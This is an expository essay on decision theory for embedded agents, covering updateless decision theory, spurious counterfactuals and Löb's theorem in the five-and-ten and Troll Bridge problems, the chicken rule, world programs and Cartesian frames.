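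In the smoking lesion problem, UDT recommends smoking. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, explains that if a lesion makes people choose to smoke without changing what they want, it must have partly determined their source code. UDT ignores this influence and treats the choice of code as entirely the agent's own. One reader thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer was close to cheating. The complaint has some force, because the recommendation to smoke follows from leaving the lesion's influence on the agent out of the world program. A functional theorist makes the same judgment when she draws no arrow from her computation to the lesion.

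The unspecified module is the weakest part of the theory, because even a module whose beliefs are all true could give terrible advice. Suppose the world program returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The module is practically certain that act 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that act 2 implies a payoff of 5, so the agent returns 2 and receives 5. Both beliefs are true, the first because its premise is false, so scoring the module by the truth of its beliefs would not detect the fault. Slepnev's agent avoids this fault by requiring proof, but it has no advice when it can't find a proof.

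### What the method needs

The agent must know the world's source code and its own. A program can contain a copy of its own code, as FDT also requires, but it can't check by itself that the copy is correct. If someone replaced the stored copy and left the rest of the program alone, the agent would have nothing to compare it with unless an outside device gave it its real code.

People don't have access to their own source code. Dai suspected that giving an agent its code was only a stopgap, and considered defining the consequences of "my choosing A" in terms of everything in the world that shares the agent's experiences and memories. A reader of AlephNeil's post objected that he and Bob might have identical experiences while hidden software made only one of them defect. Recognising equivalent programs is difficult even for an agent that knows its own code. In his examples, Dai always writes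 S wherever the agent acts, and Nesov at first thought this meant that the problem must list all the agent's copies. Dai replied that the agent is supposed to account for its copies without such a list, but admitted that the way it did so had problems he couldn't solve.

Proof time is just as important. Slepnev's search always ends because it stops at a fixed proof length, but it may not find a useful theorem by then. He considered the algorithm completely impractical and suggested that a more realistic agent might check proofs others had found, such as those in game theory books.

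The method also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent returns. A world program that inspected the agent's code, or measured how long the agent took to decide, could penalise any particular design. Games between different agents are harder still. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can prove its twin's output equals its own will cooperate. Slepnev thinks this reasoning fails if the two players' payoffs differ even slightly. To predict the other player's choice, the agent would have to prove that the other's search will not find a better option, and so would have to assume that the proof system is consistent.

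More computing power can be a disadvantage. An agent that can run the predictor's program learns what is in the box, and taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 more. A predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyses two formal cases in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The proof-searching agent takes one box in one case and both boxes in the other. One suggestion is to start with a small budget for running code and finding proofs and raise it gradually, so that the agent proves that the prediction matches its choice before it can calculate the prediction.

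Finally, the agent must be deterministic, because the proofs treat "agent() = 1" as a single fact that holds wherever the program appears. If agent() tossed a coin each time it ran, the forecast and the choice could differ. But determinism can be a disadvantage. A commenter on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT* imagines a predictor who simulates the agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it won't pick. A deterministic agent can prove only that each box will give it nothing, while an agent that chose by a coin toss the predictor couldn't foresee would win the dollar half the time.

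## Reasoning about an act that the agent will not take

Slepnev's agent compares statements it has proved about its possible acts, although it will perform only one of those acts. This is risky because a false "if" clause implies anything. If the agent proves that it won't perform an act, it can prove that the act would have a terrible result. It may then reject the act because of that result, which makes the original proof correct. Spurious counterfactuals of this kind can make an agent with complete knowledge of its situation choose the smaller of two bills.

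### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let agent() be the agent's program and world() the program that computes its payoff, the value of the bill it takes. The agent knows the code of both programs. In *Embedded Agency*, the agent decides as follows.

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and if agent() = 10 then world() = y".
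2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

This looks safe, since the ten is worth more than the five. But suppose there were a proof of the following statement P: "if agent() = 5 then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then world() = 0".

1. The agent would find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it would return 5.
2. The payoff would then be 5, so the first half of P would be true.
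3. "agent() = 10" would be false, so the second half of P would be true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself, because they use only the two programs. The steps don't yet show that P has a proof. Showing that requires a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □X for "X is provable", this is

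□(□P → P) → □P

People who trust a system expect "if P is provable, then P is true" to hold for every P. Löb's theorem shows that the system can prove this only when it can also prove P. For example, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved it would also prove that 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states for PA, therefore follows from Löb's theorem.

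The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". It assumes that the system proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S.
2. The system also proves that S is provable, because it can verify its own proofs.
3. Combining these, it proves P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
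4. By the assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
5. Step 4 is the sentence S, and the system can carry out all the reasoning that led to it. So S is provable.
6. By steps 4 and 5, the system proves P.

This argument needs few assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three rules about provability that, together with self-referring sentences, are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include the same rules, and they become inconsistent when self-referring sentences are added. For example, logics of knowledge usually assume, for every P, that if the agent knows P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic then proves every statement. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this problem.

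In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. Because the agent's search is limited, a rigorous argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The agent finds the proof only if it searches long enough, so giving it more time can cause the mistake but won't correct it.

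### Which proof the agent finds first

*Embedded Agency* concedes that this agent is slightly rigged, since it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent that accepted any proofs about the two payoffs, and looked for short ones first, would quickly prove that each bill is worth its face value and take the ten. But if we replace world() with a complicated program that always gives the same payoffs, the proofs of the real payoffs become longer. The spurious proof hardly changes, so the agent may find it first.

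In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly when this happens for one class of agents. Each agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any statement is provable. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then performs the act with the highest recorded payoff.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each act and the payoff it checks first for each act. If the agent is choosing between the two bills and ties go to the ten, it takes the five exactly when the first payoff it checks for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it checks for the five. For example, it takes the five if it starts with 0 for the ten and 5 for the five.

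1. If the system proved that the agent won't take the ten, it would also prove "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0".
2. The agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and so take the five.
3. A proof that the agent won't take the ten would therefore be correct. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

If the agent had started its search with the value 10 for taking the ten, it would have recorded 10 and taken the ten. The argument also requires the agent to know its own search order, because otherwise it couldn't infer from the existence of a proof that it would find that proof first.

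Certainty causes trouble for an agent that conditions on its acts, since it can't condition on an act to which it gives probability zero. But adding a little doubt often isn't enough to solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof for that case.

An agent that is unsure what it will do can still misjudge the alternative. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines itself malfunctioning and suffering the consequences, so it goes left even if the right path is better. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent that conditions on taking the best act concludes that it should pay a large sum to have itself reset.

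### The chicken rule

Nesov's solution was to ensure that the agent could never prove it would reject an act. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) includes this safeguard as the first step of a new decision procedure.

1. If the system proves that the agent won't perform some act, the agent performs that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, the agent finds a payoff that the system proves would follow.
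3. It performs the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Under this rule, if the system proves that the agent won't perform an act, the agent performs it. The system would then have proved something false, so a sound system, one that proves only true statements, never proves that the agent won't perform an act.

The chicken rule removes the spurious proof from the five-and-ten problem. The system proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" from the code of world(). If it also proved "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", it could conclude that the agent won't take the ten. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so a sound system can't prove the second statement. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leaves 1,000,000 and 1,000 as the only provable payoffs, so the agent takes one box. The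 oracle removes the arbitrary limit on proof length that Slepnev's earlier agent needed.

Benson-Tilsen's agent gets the same protection if it begins its search, for every act, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. He proves that no other search order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind. He isn't satisfied with the chicken rule, because an agent that follows it seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself. He also doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

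The protection doesn't cover other programs that an agent might want to evaluate. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns "Low", for a payoff of 1, in a world where "Med" would give 2 and "High" would give 3. Since the program provably never returns "Med", a proof search can conclude that "Med" would give 3 and recommend it as the best choice. It isn't clear what it would mean for such a program to choose "High", and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

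### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule keeps every act compatible with the agent's axioms, but it could also make the agent perform an act it would normally reject. This would happen if the agent's system proved that the agent won't perform the act. A sound system can't prove this, but the agent can't prove that its system is sound. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent's payoff depends on this possibility.

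An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. *Troll Bridge* attributes the results to Sam Eisenstat.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The argument is easiest to follow with a simple agent that crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives it 10. This agent comes from *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, an earlier presentation of the problem without the troll.

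1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA must also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
3. PA can verify that this second proof makes the agent cross. It therefore proves that the agent gets both −10 and 10, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", that statement is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

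The agent therefore wades through the stream. This decision is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. But the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it should be unsure.

The example was designed to refute the idea that proof length separates real consequences from spurious ones. Even if the agent's search has a limit, PA still has a short proof that crossing leads to disaster. PA also has a proof of the opposite, which traces the agent's computation to show that it doesn't cross, but that proof is much longer. An agent that prefers the shorter proof therefore selects the misleading statement.

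An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, since it could accept a small risk. Suppose the agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes and follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it perform any act it gives probability zero. Otherwise it maximises expected utility and doesn't cross in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

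Suppose again that the agent can prove crossing leads to −10, and that it crosses. Crossing has a lower expected utility than wading, so the agent must be following the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing leads to −10. If the agent had thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would have had an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it wades. It would wade even if the explosion had a utility of −0.000001.

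In a related problem, Löb's theorem prevents a logical agent from trusting its own future reasoning. Probabilities have been more useful there than in Troll Bridge, where even a probabilistic agent must accept what it has proved. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones, keep their properties over time.

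Experience doesn't necessarily help. *Troll Bridge* also considers an agent that occasionally crosses at random to find out what happens. If the troll treats random crossing as a bad reason, the same kind of proof applies. Another agent learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. It might cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

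One reader thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. But only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would explode. *Troll Bridge* replies by comparing the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it, and a mad player would go on to lose. She can't know that the move is mad until she has worked out its consequences for a sane player. This reply is convincing as an account of how to compare options, but it doesn't make crossing provably safe.

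Dropping the chicken rule would prevent this version of the problem but would allow the ordinary spurious proofs again. *Troll Bridge* draws no firm conclusion about whether agents need a different account of counterfactuals or must accept that some problems are too hard.

### Why surgery avoids these failures

Surgery handles the five-and-ten problem easily. A causal model has one equation that determines the act from the agent's code and another that sets the payoff to the value of the bill. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent deletes the first equation and sets the act to 10. The second equation then gives a payoff of 10. Even if the agent's code makes it take the five, the model implied this only through the deleted equation, so supposing that the agent takes the ten causes no contradiction.

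Causal surgery would also lead an agent to cross the bridge. *Troll Bridge* compares the problem to the smoking lesion, with faulty logic in place of the lesion and crossing in place of smoking. An agent that searches for proofs treats its act as something it has observed, much as EDT does, and infers that its logic is faulty. A CDT agent would cut the link from its logic to its act. If it were 99% confident that its logic was sound, it would remain so while considering crossing, and would value crossing at 9.8.

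The AI safety researcher Koen Holtman describes the contrast as one between two ways of using a knowledge base, the collection of facts a program reasons from. Suppose a vase has broken and the floor is wet, and someone asks whether the floor would have been dry if the vase hadn't broken. A program could add "the vase is not broken" to a knowledge base that already contains "the vase is broken". Ordinary logic can prove any answer from that contradiction, so the program would need special rules for handling it. Alternatively, the program could first remove the fact that the vase is broken, along with anything that implies it, and then reason normally.

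Holtman prefers to edit the knowledge base, as Pearl does. He accepts that there is often more than one way to do this, and that different edits can give different answers. As a designer he sees this as useful freedom, though he thinks it would trouble a philosopher who wanted a single correct meaning for every counterfactual sentence. Editing is also harder for an agent with copies, because it has to know where they all are before it can edit them. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* pointed out that anyone who could find every instance of the agent in the world would already have solved the problem that the proof search was meant to solve.

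### Testing proofs against the axioms of surgery

Proofs and surgery can also be compared by their formal properties. In 1998, David Galles and Pearl published axioms for counterfactuals in causal models. After a 2015 decision theory workshop, one participant tested whether proofs satisfy three of these axioms. The participant replaced "setting X to x would make Y equal y" with "the system proves that x implies y".

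| Axiom | What it requires in a causal model | Does it hold for proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | If setting X to x would make W equal w, then also setting W to w changes nothing else | Always |
| Effectiveness | Setting X to x makes X equal x | Always |
| Reversibility | With X set to x, if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y without either setting | Not always |

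The twins show how reversibility can fail. Let x be "the twins are identical", y "the first twin cooperates" and w "the second twin cooperates". The system can prove that if the twins are identical and one cooperates, so does the other. But it doesn't follow that identical twins cooperate, because both might defect. To reach that conclusion, the system would also have to prove that at least one of them cooperates.

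In a causal model without loops, two variables can't each influence the other, so the model can't represent this case. Failing the third test may therefore be harmless, or even desirable, for a method meant to handle copies.

Passing the tests provides little reassurance, however. If the system proves that the agent won't take the ten, then "the agent takes the ten" implies everything, so all three axioms hold for it, but it also implies that the payoff is both 10 and 0. In a causal model the payoff would have only one value, because the equations have exactly one solution after any intervention. The axioms assume this uniqueness, so satisfying them doesn't rule out the spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem.

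### Doing without impossible suppositions

FDT relies on logically impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic such a supposition would break, and how this would affect other logical statements. They aren't sure whether these questions have meaningful answers.

In 2020, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed two ways to avoid reasoning about logically impossible worlds. She imagined a robot that learns its source code is A, considers acts X and Y, and performs X. Later it runs A and finds that A always outputs X in that situation. The robot still believes that it could have performed Y, but a world in which A outputs Y is logically impossible.

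One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had performed Y. Before acting, the robot was merely unsure what it would do, so it could choose by using plain "if" statements, as Slepnev's agent does, without claiming that they describe real alternatives. But these statements become trivial for anyone who knows what the robot did, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

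Nonrealism also leaves the agent open to spurious counterfactuals. Taylor thought that it probably needed something like the chicken rule, and agreed that Troll Bridge would then be a problem. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, objected that plain "if" statements were the wrong tool for a nonrealist. He preferred conditional probabilities, but thought that defining them by the usual ratio made them too similar to the plain "if" to escape Troll Bridge. He claimed that an agent that treated conditional probabilities as basic could use a procedure like EDT and solve both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem.

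Taylor's other alternative, which she had come to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had performed Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been some other program, B, and the robot would have seen B. The supposition no longer requires a program to give an output that it can't give. A proof that A outputs X also doesn't make Y look disastrous, because the robot doesn't have program A in the world where it performs Y. Taylor concluded that the agent wouldn't need the chicken rule.

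Demski worried that Taylor's proposal only moved the contradiction to an earlier point, since the programmers' work would still lead to A. Taylor answered that their work would have been different too, and that the differences would trace back to different initial conditions, laws or random events. Her proposal therefore resembles Dorr and Goodman's view that the distant past would have been slightly different if someone had acted differently.

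Demski's main objection was that a world in which the agent has different code may differ from ours in ways that are irrelevant to the choice. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between going left for a reward of 10 and going right for a reward of 5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it must imagine a program that would go right despite this experience. Such a program might be most likely in a world where this kind of choice is very rare and going right usually yields 100. The agent would then expect 100 from going right, so it would go right and get 5.

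He also sketched how this could keep happening. Suppose the alternative programs contain exceptions, so that the Nth program goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. If a tenth of these programs belong to worlds with much higher rewards than ours, the agent will probably find one of them by about N = 10. Whenever it had gone right in only a tenth of its choices, it would go right again to match that program, so it could never learn to go left much more than 90% of the time.

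Taylor replied that every approach has to imagine something odd. If an agent designed to maximise a certain quantity goes right, then either going right maximises that quantity, or the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. She thought the first possibility was the strangest, yet a logically impossible supposition requires it. She accepted that the other two could also lead to strange worlds, and compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion problem, because her proposal and EDT both treat an agent's policy as determining what kind of agent it is. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it.

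Taylor correctly says that a known maximiser would be unlikely to go right, but this doesn't answer Demski's objection. The agent needs to know what it would get by going right in its actual situation, and it may not be able to learn that from a world with a different history.

A more cautious version would replace A with a program that is identical except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to carry out her proposal. This change would keep the imagined world closer to ours, but it is nearly the same as surgery on the code. The modeller must either imagine something that made the programmers write the exception or cut the link between their work and the code. Taylor also noted that a troll could treat an exception in the code as a bad reason for crossing the bridge.

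## Whether the world divides into a part that depends on the agent and a part that does not

To imagine a different act, an agent changes part of its world model and keeps the rest fixed. Causal surgery keeps fixed everything the act doesn't cause, while a dependence-based method keeps fixed everything the decision doesn't determine, wherever the decision computation runs. Both methods therefore need to divide the world into a part that depends on the agent and a part that doesn't. Even in Newcomb's problem, which has only four possible outcomes, the outcomes don't determine where that division goes.

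### Two tables for the same outcomes

One way to identify an outcome of Newcomb's problem is by the agent's act and the contents of the opaque box.

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Knowing both the act and whether the prediction is correct is also enough to identify the outcome. For example, if the agent takes both boxes and the prediction is correct, the opaque box must be empty.

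| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The tables contain the same four outcomes, but the two in the bottom row are swapped. An agent who holds the contents fixed compares the acts within each column of the upper table, where taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more. An agent who holds correctness fixed uses the lower table. If she is 99% confident that the prediction is right, she gets the same figures as an evidential theorist, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. She should therefore take one box, though not because of dominance, since two boxes would be better if the prediction were wrong.

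Suppose an agent takes one box and finds the million. If she had taken both boxes, she would have had 1,001,000 according to the upper table and 1,000 according to the lower one. The tables have the same possible outcomes and the same available actions, and differ only in which outcomes are alternatives to each other.

Adding probabilities doesn't settle this. The predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of player, so the prediction's correctness is statistically independent of the act, but the contents are not. Causally it is the other way round, because the act can't affect the contents but helps make the prediction right or wrong. Anyone who wants to hold fixed "whatever is independent of the act" first has to say which kind of independence they mean.

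Whether the world itself favours one table could be a question about the agent's physical boundary, about what programs compute, or about how an agent represents its options.

### Where the agent ends

An agent's act is hard to identify in a physical description of the world. Causal surgery requires a graph in which the act is a single variable, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description would contain only transistors, neurons or smaller particles. The modeller has to draw a boundary around some of them and label what happens inside it "the agent's act". Soares and Fallenstein think this could become quite difficult if an agent spread itself over several machines.

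A trading program might run on two servers, each of which places half of an order. If the act is defined as one server's message, surgery on the act leaves the other half of the order unchanged, but if it is defined as both messages, surgery changes the whole order. The physical facts are the same under both definitions, and the program faces a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma with itself.

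The boundary can also be somewhere unexpected. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit on real hardware. The resulting device used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Modelling the board as a separate system would have left out the source of its output.

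Soares and Fallenstein accept that an agent can often ignore its parts and treat its act as a basic variable, but they doubt that this will always identify the best act. Their example is an agent that might overheat because some acts take more computation than others. Surgery makes this hard to represent because it sets the act to a new value without the processing that would have led to it, and so leaves out the heat from that processing. They think a graphical model could probably include such effects, though it isn't yet obvious how.

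According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, the lesson of *Embedded Agency* is that there is "no clean, sharp dividing line" between an agent and its environment. This vagueness is often harmless. When someone picks up a ten-dollar bill, for example, it doesn't matter whether her act begins in her brain or in her hand. But it does matter if a predictor has scanned her brain, because surgery at the hand leaves the forecast unchanged, while surgery on the brain before the scan changes it. Even if she knew exactly which particles influenced which others, she still wouldn't know where to perform the surgery.

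### A world written as a function of a strategy

A modeller could avoid physics and describe the world as a program. An embedded agent has no function that it can feed different acts into, but someone stating a decision problem might be able to write one. Nesov argued about this with a critic of his world programs, who proposed the following format.

1. Someone writes a world program whose only input is a strategy, a rule that returns a decision when it receives the information available to the agent.
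2. The decision theory receives the code of the world program and returns a strategy.
3. The world program runs with this strategy, calling it wherever the agent acts and wherever someone predicts the agent.

If s is the strategy, B is the content of the opaque box and T is the thousand dollars that only a two-boxer collects, Newcomb's problem becomes

world(s) = B(s()) + T(s())

In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxing strategy yields 1,000,000 and a two-boxing strategy yields 1,000. The division between what depends on the agent and what does not is explicit, because the agent can affect the outcome only through the input s. The critic thought that Nesov's programs were not proper functions, because they also referred to the agent outside the input, and that this caused what Nesov called explicit dependence bias.

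Nesov asked how anyone could check that a world program had no further dependence on the agent. The critic suggested compiling it, because a compiler reports any undefined symbol. But a copy of the agent with every symbol renamed would pass this check. So would a scrambled copy running inside several layers of emulated computers, in a program that also contained a planet and a few billion people.

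The critic replied that such a copy couldn't be there, because the world program is written before anyone has chosen a strategy. The critic allowed that a problem may contain copies of the agent, but said its author must then include the rule for copying, or the supposed copies are unrelated agents. Nesov answered that a copier needs only the agent's code, which exists before any strategy does.

His answer can be made exact. Let D be the code of the decision theory, and let W be a world program that contains D and a description of itself:

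W(s) = B(D(W)()) + T(s())

Here D(W) is the strategy that D returns when it receives W. Every symbol has a definition, and the author can finish W before anyone runs D, so writing the world first doesn't exclude a hidden copy of D. Since D can't calculate D(W) without running itself, suppose it treats that value as unknown but fixed. Taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 more, so D returns a two-boxing strategy, the predictor's copy does the same, and the payoff is 1,000.

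The critic can still object that W is a bad model of Newcomb's problem because the forecast should have gone through s. People who invent thought experiments can reasonably follow that rule, but an agent in an existing world can't assume that its world follows it, since, as Nesov pointed out, nobody gets to choose the real world. The critic also said that the two approaches are interchangeable if one translates the definitions appropriately. But finding that translation is most of the agent's problem, and knowing that a correct one exists doesn't help the agent find it.

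A world program could be a plain table that lists the payoff of every strategy, leaving no code that could hide a copy of the agent. Nesov thought this was too restrictive, and noticed that it might not remove the dependence. Someone might run the agent, see it take both boxes, and write down a table in which one box pays 0 and two boxes pay 1,000. The table's entries would then depend on what the agent chose, even though the table contains no copy of it.

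### What undecidability shows

Nesov suspected that no algorithm could detect every hidden dependence on an agent. A related problem is certainly unsolvable, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they return the same output. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program halts by comparing "run that program, then return 1" with "return 1". The two return the same output exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

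This rules out a universal test for copies, but an agent can still recognise some of them. A copy with renamed symbols is easy to identify, and Slepnev's proof-searching agent can recognise some less obvious equivalents. The result also doesn't apply to programs that take no input and are certain to halt, since anyone with enough time can run both and compare. An agent inside the world may not have enough time, and it would have to run itself as one of the programs.

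Undecidability limits what a general procedure can find out about whether two programs agree, but it doesn't imply that there is no fact about whether they do. The limit applies to Nesov's agent as much as to the critic's.

Even a perfect test for equal outputs wouldn't identify the part of the world that depends on the agent. A program that always returns 1 has the same output as an agent that returns 1 to take one box, but the program doesn't depend on the agent's decision. To distinguish the program from a real copy of the agent, we have to ask what each would have returned if the agent had decided differently, which is the question that the division was supposed to help answer.

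### Cartesian frames

The division might instead belong to a representation of the world, with no single correct version to discover. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, develop this idea mathematically. Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function

· : A × E → W

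which gives a world a · e for every pair of options. The result looks like an ordinary decision table with worlds as its entries. Each frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment.

Both tables for Newcomb's problem are frames over the same four worlds, and other frames over those worlds are possible. In the table below, an agent controls a property if one of its options guarantees the property and another rules it out, whatever the environment does.

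| Agent's options | Environment's options | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| One box, two boxes | Full, empty | The number of boxes taken |
| One box, two boxes | Right, wrong | The number of boxes taken |
| Full, empty | One box, two boxes | The contents |
| All four worlds | A single option | Everything |
| A single option | All four worlds | Nothing |

The third frame represents the predictor's position, the fourth a team of player and predictor, and the last a powerless bystander. Swapping the agent and the environment always produces another frame, so the definition doesn't require the "agent" to think. For example, the weather could be the agent in a frame about umbrellas.

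Garrabrant and his co-authors compare frames by means of morphisms, which let the agent of one frame take the place of the agent of another. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a function g from A to B together with a function h from F back to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. In their example, a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway discovers a third road through the countryside. There is a morphism from her old frame to her new one, because she can still do everything she could do before.

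There is no morphism in either direction between the two frames for Newcomb's player, even though both give the player control over exactly the same thing. In a morphism from the contents frame to the correctness frame, g must map each act to itself, since the worlds record how many boxes the player took. The function h must then map "right" to either "full" or "empty", and the same choice must work for both acts. But taking one box requires "full" and taking two requires "empty", so no such h exists. The reverse direction fails in the same way.

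A frame also needs a world for every pair of options. If the predictor is infallible, an agent never takes one box and finds it empty, or takes both and finds the million. Suppose W contains only the two remaining worlds. Then no frame can combine both acts with both contents, because two of the four pairs have no world to map to. Apart from duplicate columns, the only frame in which the player chooses an act has a single environment option, and in it taking one box yields 1,000,000 while taking both yields 1,000. The dispute about where to divide the world therefore becomes one about which worlds to include in W. A causal theorist would put the missing two back, much as she does when she takes Ahmed's bets on the distant past seriously.

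### Teams, copies and levels of detail

The twins from the prisoner's dilemma show how frames with different boundaries can be related. Let W contain the four combinations of acts, and begin with a frame in which a team of both twins chooses the combination. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two ways to make a smaller agent from a larger one. In externalising, the modeller moves some of the agent's choices into the environment. If the second twin's act becomes part of the environment, the result is the first twin's frame as a causal theorist draws it, and defecting is worth 1 more in each column. In committing, the modeller deletes some of the agent's options. If the team commits to acting identically, it faces the choice as described in FDT, between "both cooperate", worth 2 to each twin, and "both defect", worth 1 to each.

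Both smaller agents are subagents of the team, as Garrabrant and colleagues define the term. The same operations would apply to the trading program on two servers, so the theory can precisely describe an agent with uncertain boundaries, but it doesn't determine which description a twin should use when it decides. "Cartesian Frames" starts by assuming that an agent can choose freely among its options, so a frame doesn't explain how a deterministic program could have done anything else. The paper also leaves probabilities over the environment's options for later work, and without them a frame gives no expected utilities.

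Frames can also differ in their level of detail. In another of the paper's examples, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment determines whether the available fruit is an apple or an orange and whether there is any chocolate. A detailed frame has four columns, one for each combination of fruit and chocolate availability. If only her enjoyment of the snack matters and she likes both fruits equally, each apple column is identical to the matching orange column, so two columns are enough.

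Leaving out details can be risky, though. Suppose the agent that might overheat can reach the same answer by a short calculation or a long one. In a model that records only the answers, the two options have identical rows, so the modeller may treat them as one. A more detailed model includes a world in which the long calculation damages the machine. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with a problem that the statistician L. J. Savage raised about decision theory in general, which is that the best act in a simplified problem may not be the best once the details are restored. They use frames to state the problem but don't claim to solve it.

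### Controlling and observing

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, where Garrabrant first presented the theory, describes an agent that can see the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It has four options: carry one always, never, only in rain or only in sun. We could treat carrying and not carrying as the basic options, as most people would, and the other two as policies built from them. We could equally treat matching the umbrella to the weather and not matching it as the basic options. "Always carry one" is then the more complicated policy of matching in rain and not matching in sun. Neither description is more fundamental in the theory. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is correct when it matches the agent's choice, so the tables at the beginning of this section differ in a similar way.

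In this theory, an agent observes a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. More exactly, for any two of its options, it must have a third with the same result as the first whenever the property holds and the same result as the second whenever it doesn't. An agent therefore can't observe anything it controls.

1. Suppose an agent observes a property S, and for some state of the environment, option a leads to a world with S and option b to a world without it.
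2. Since the agent observes S, it has an option c that gives the same result as b if S holds and the same result as a if it doesn't.
3. If c leads to a world with S, that world must be the one b leads to, which lacks S.
4. If c leads to a world without S, that world must be the one a leads to, which has S.
5. Both cases are contradictory, so an agent that observes S can't affect whether S holds.

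This has an odd consequence for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees the million before choosing. Suppose the predictor is infallible and fills the box only for agents who would take that box alone on seeing it full. If the agent's options are policies, and the contents follow from the policy, the agent controls the contents and so, by the theorem, doesn't formally observe them, even though it sees them. If the modeller instead makes the contents part of the environment, the agent observes them but can't control them. Updateless agents reason in the first way, and agents who take the visible money as given reason in the second. The division therefore also affects whether an agent may treat what it sees as settled.

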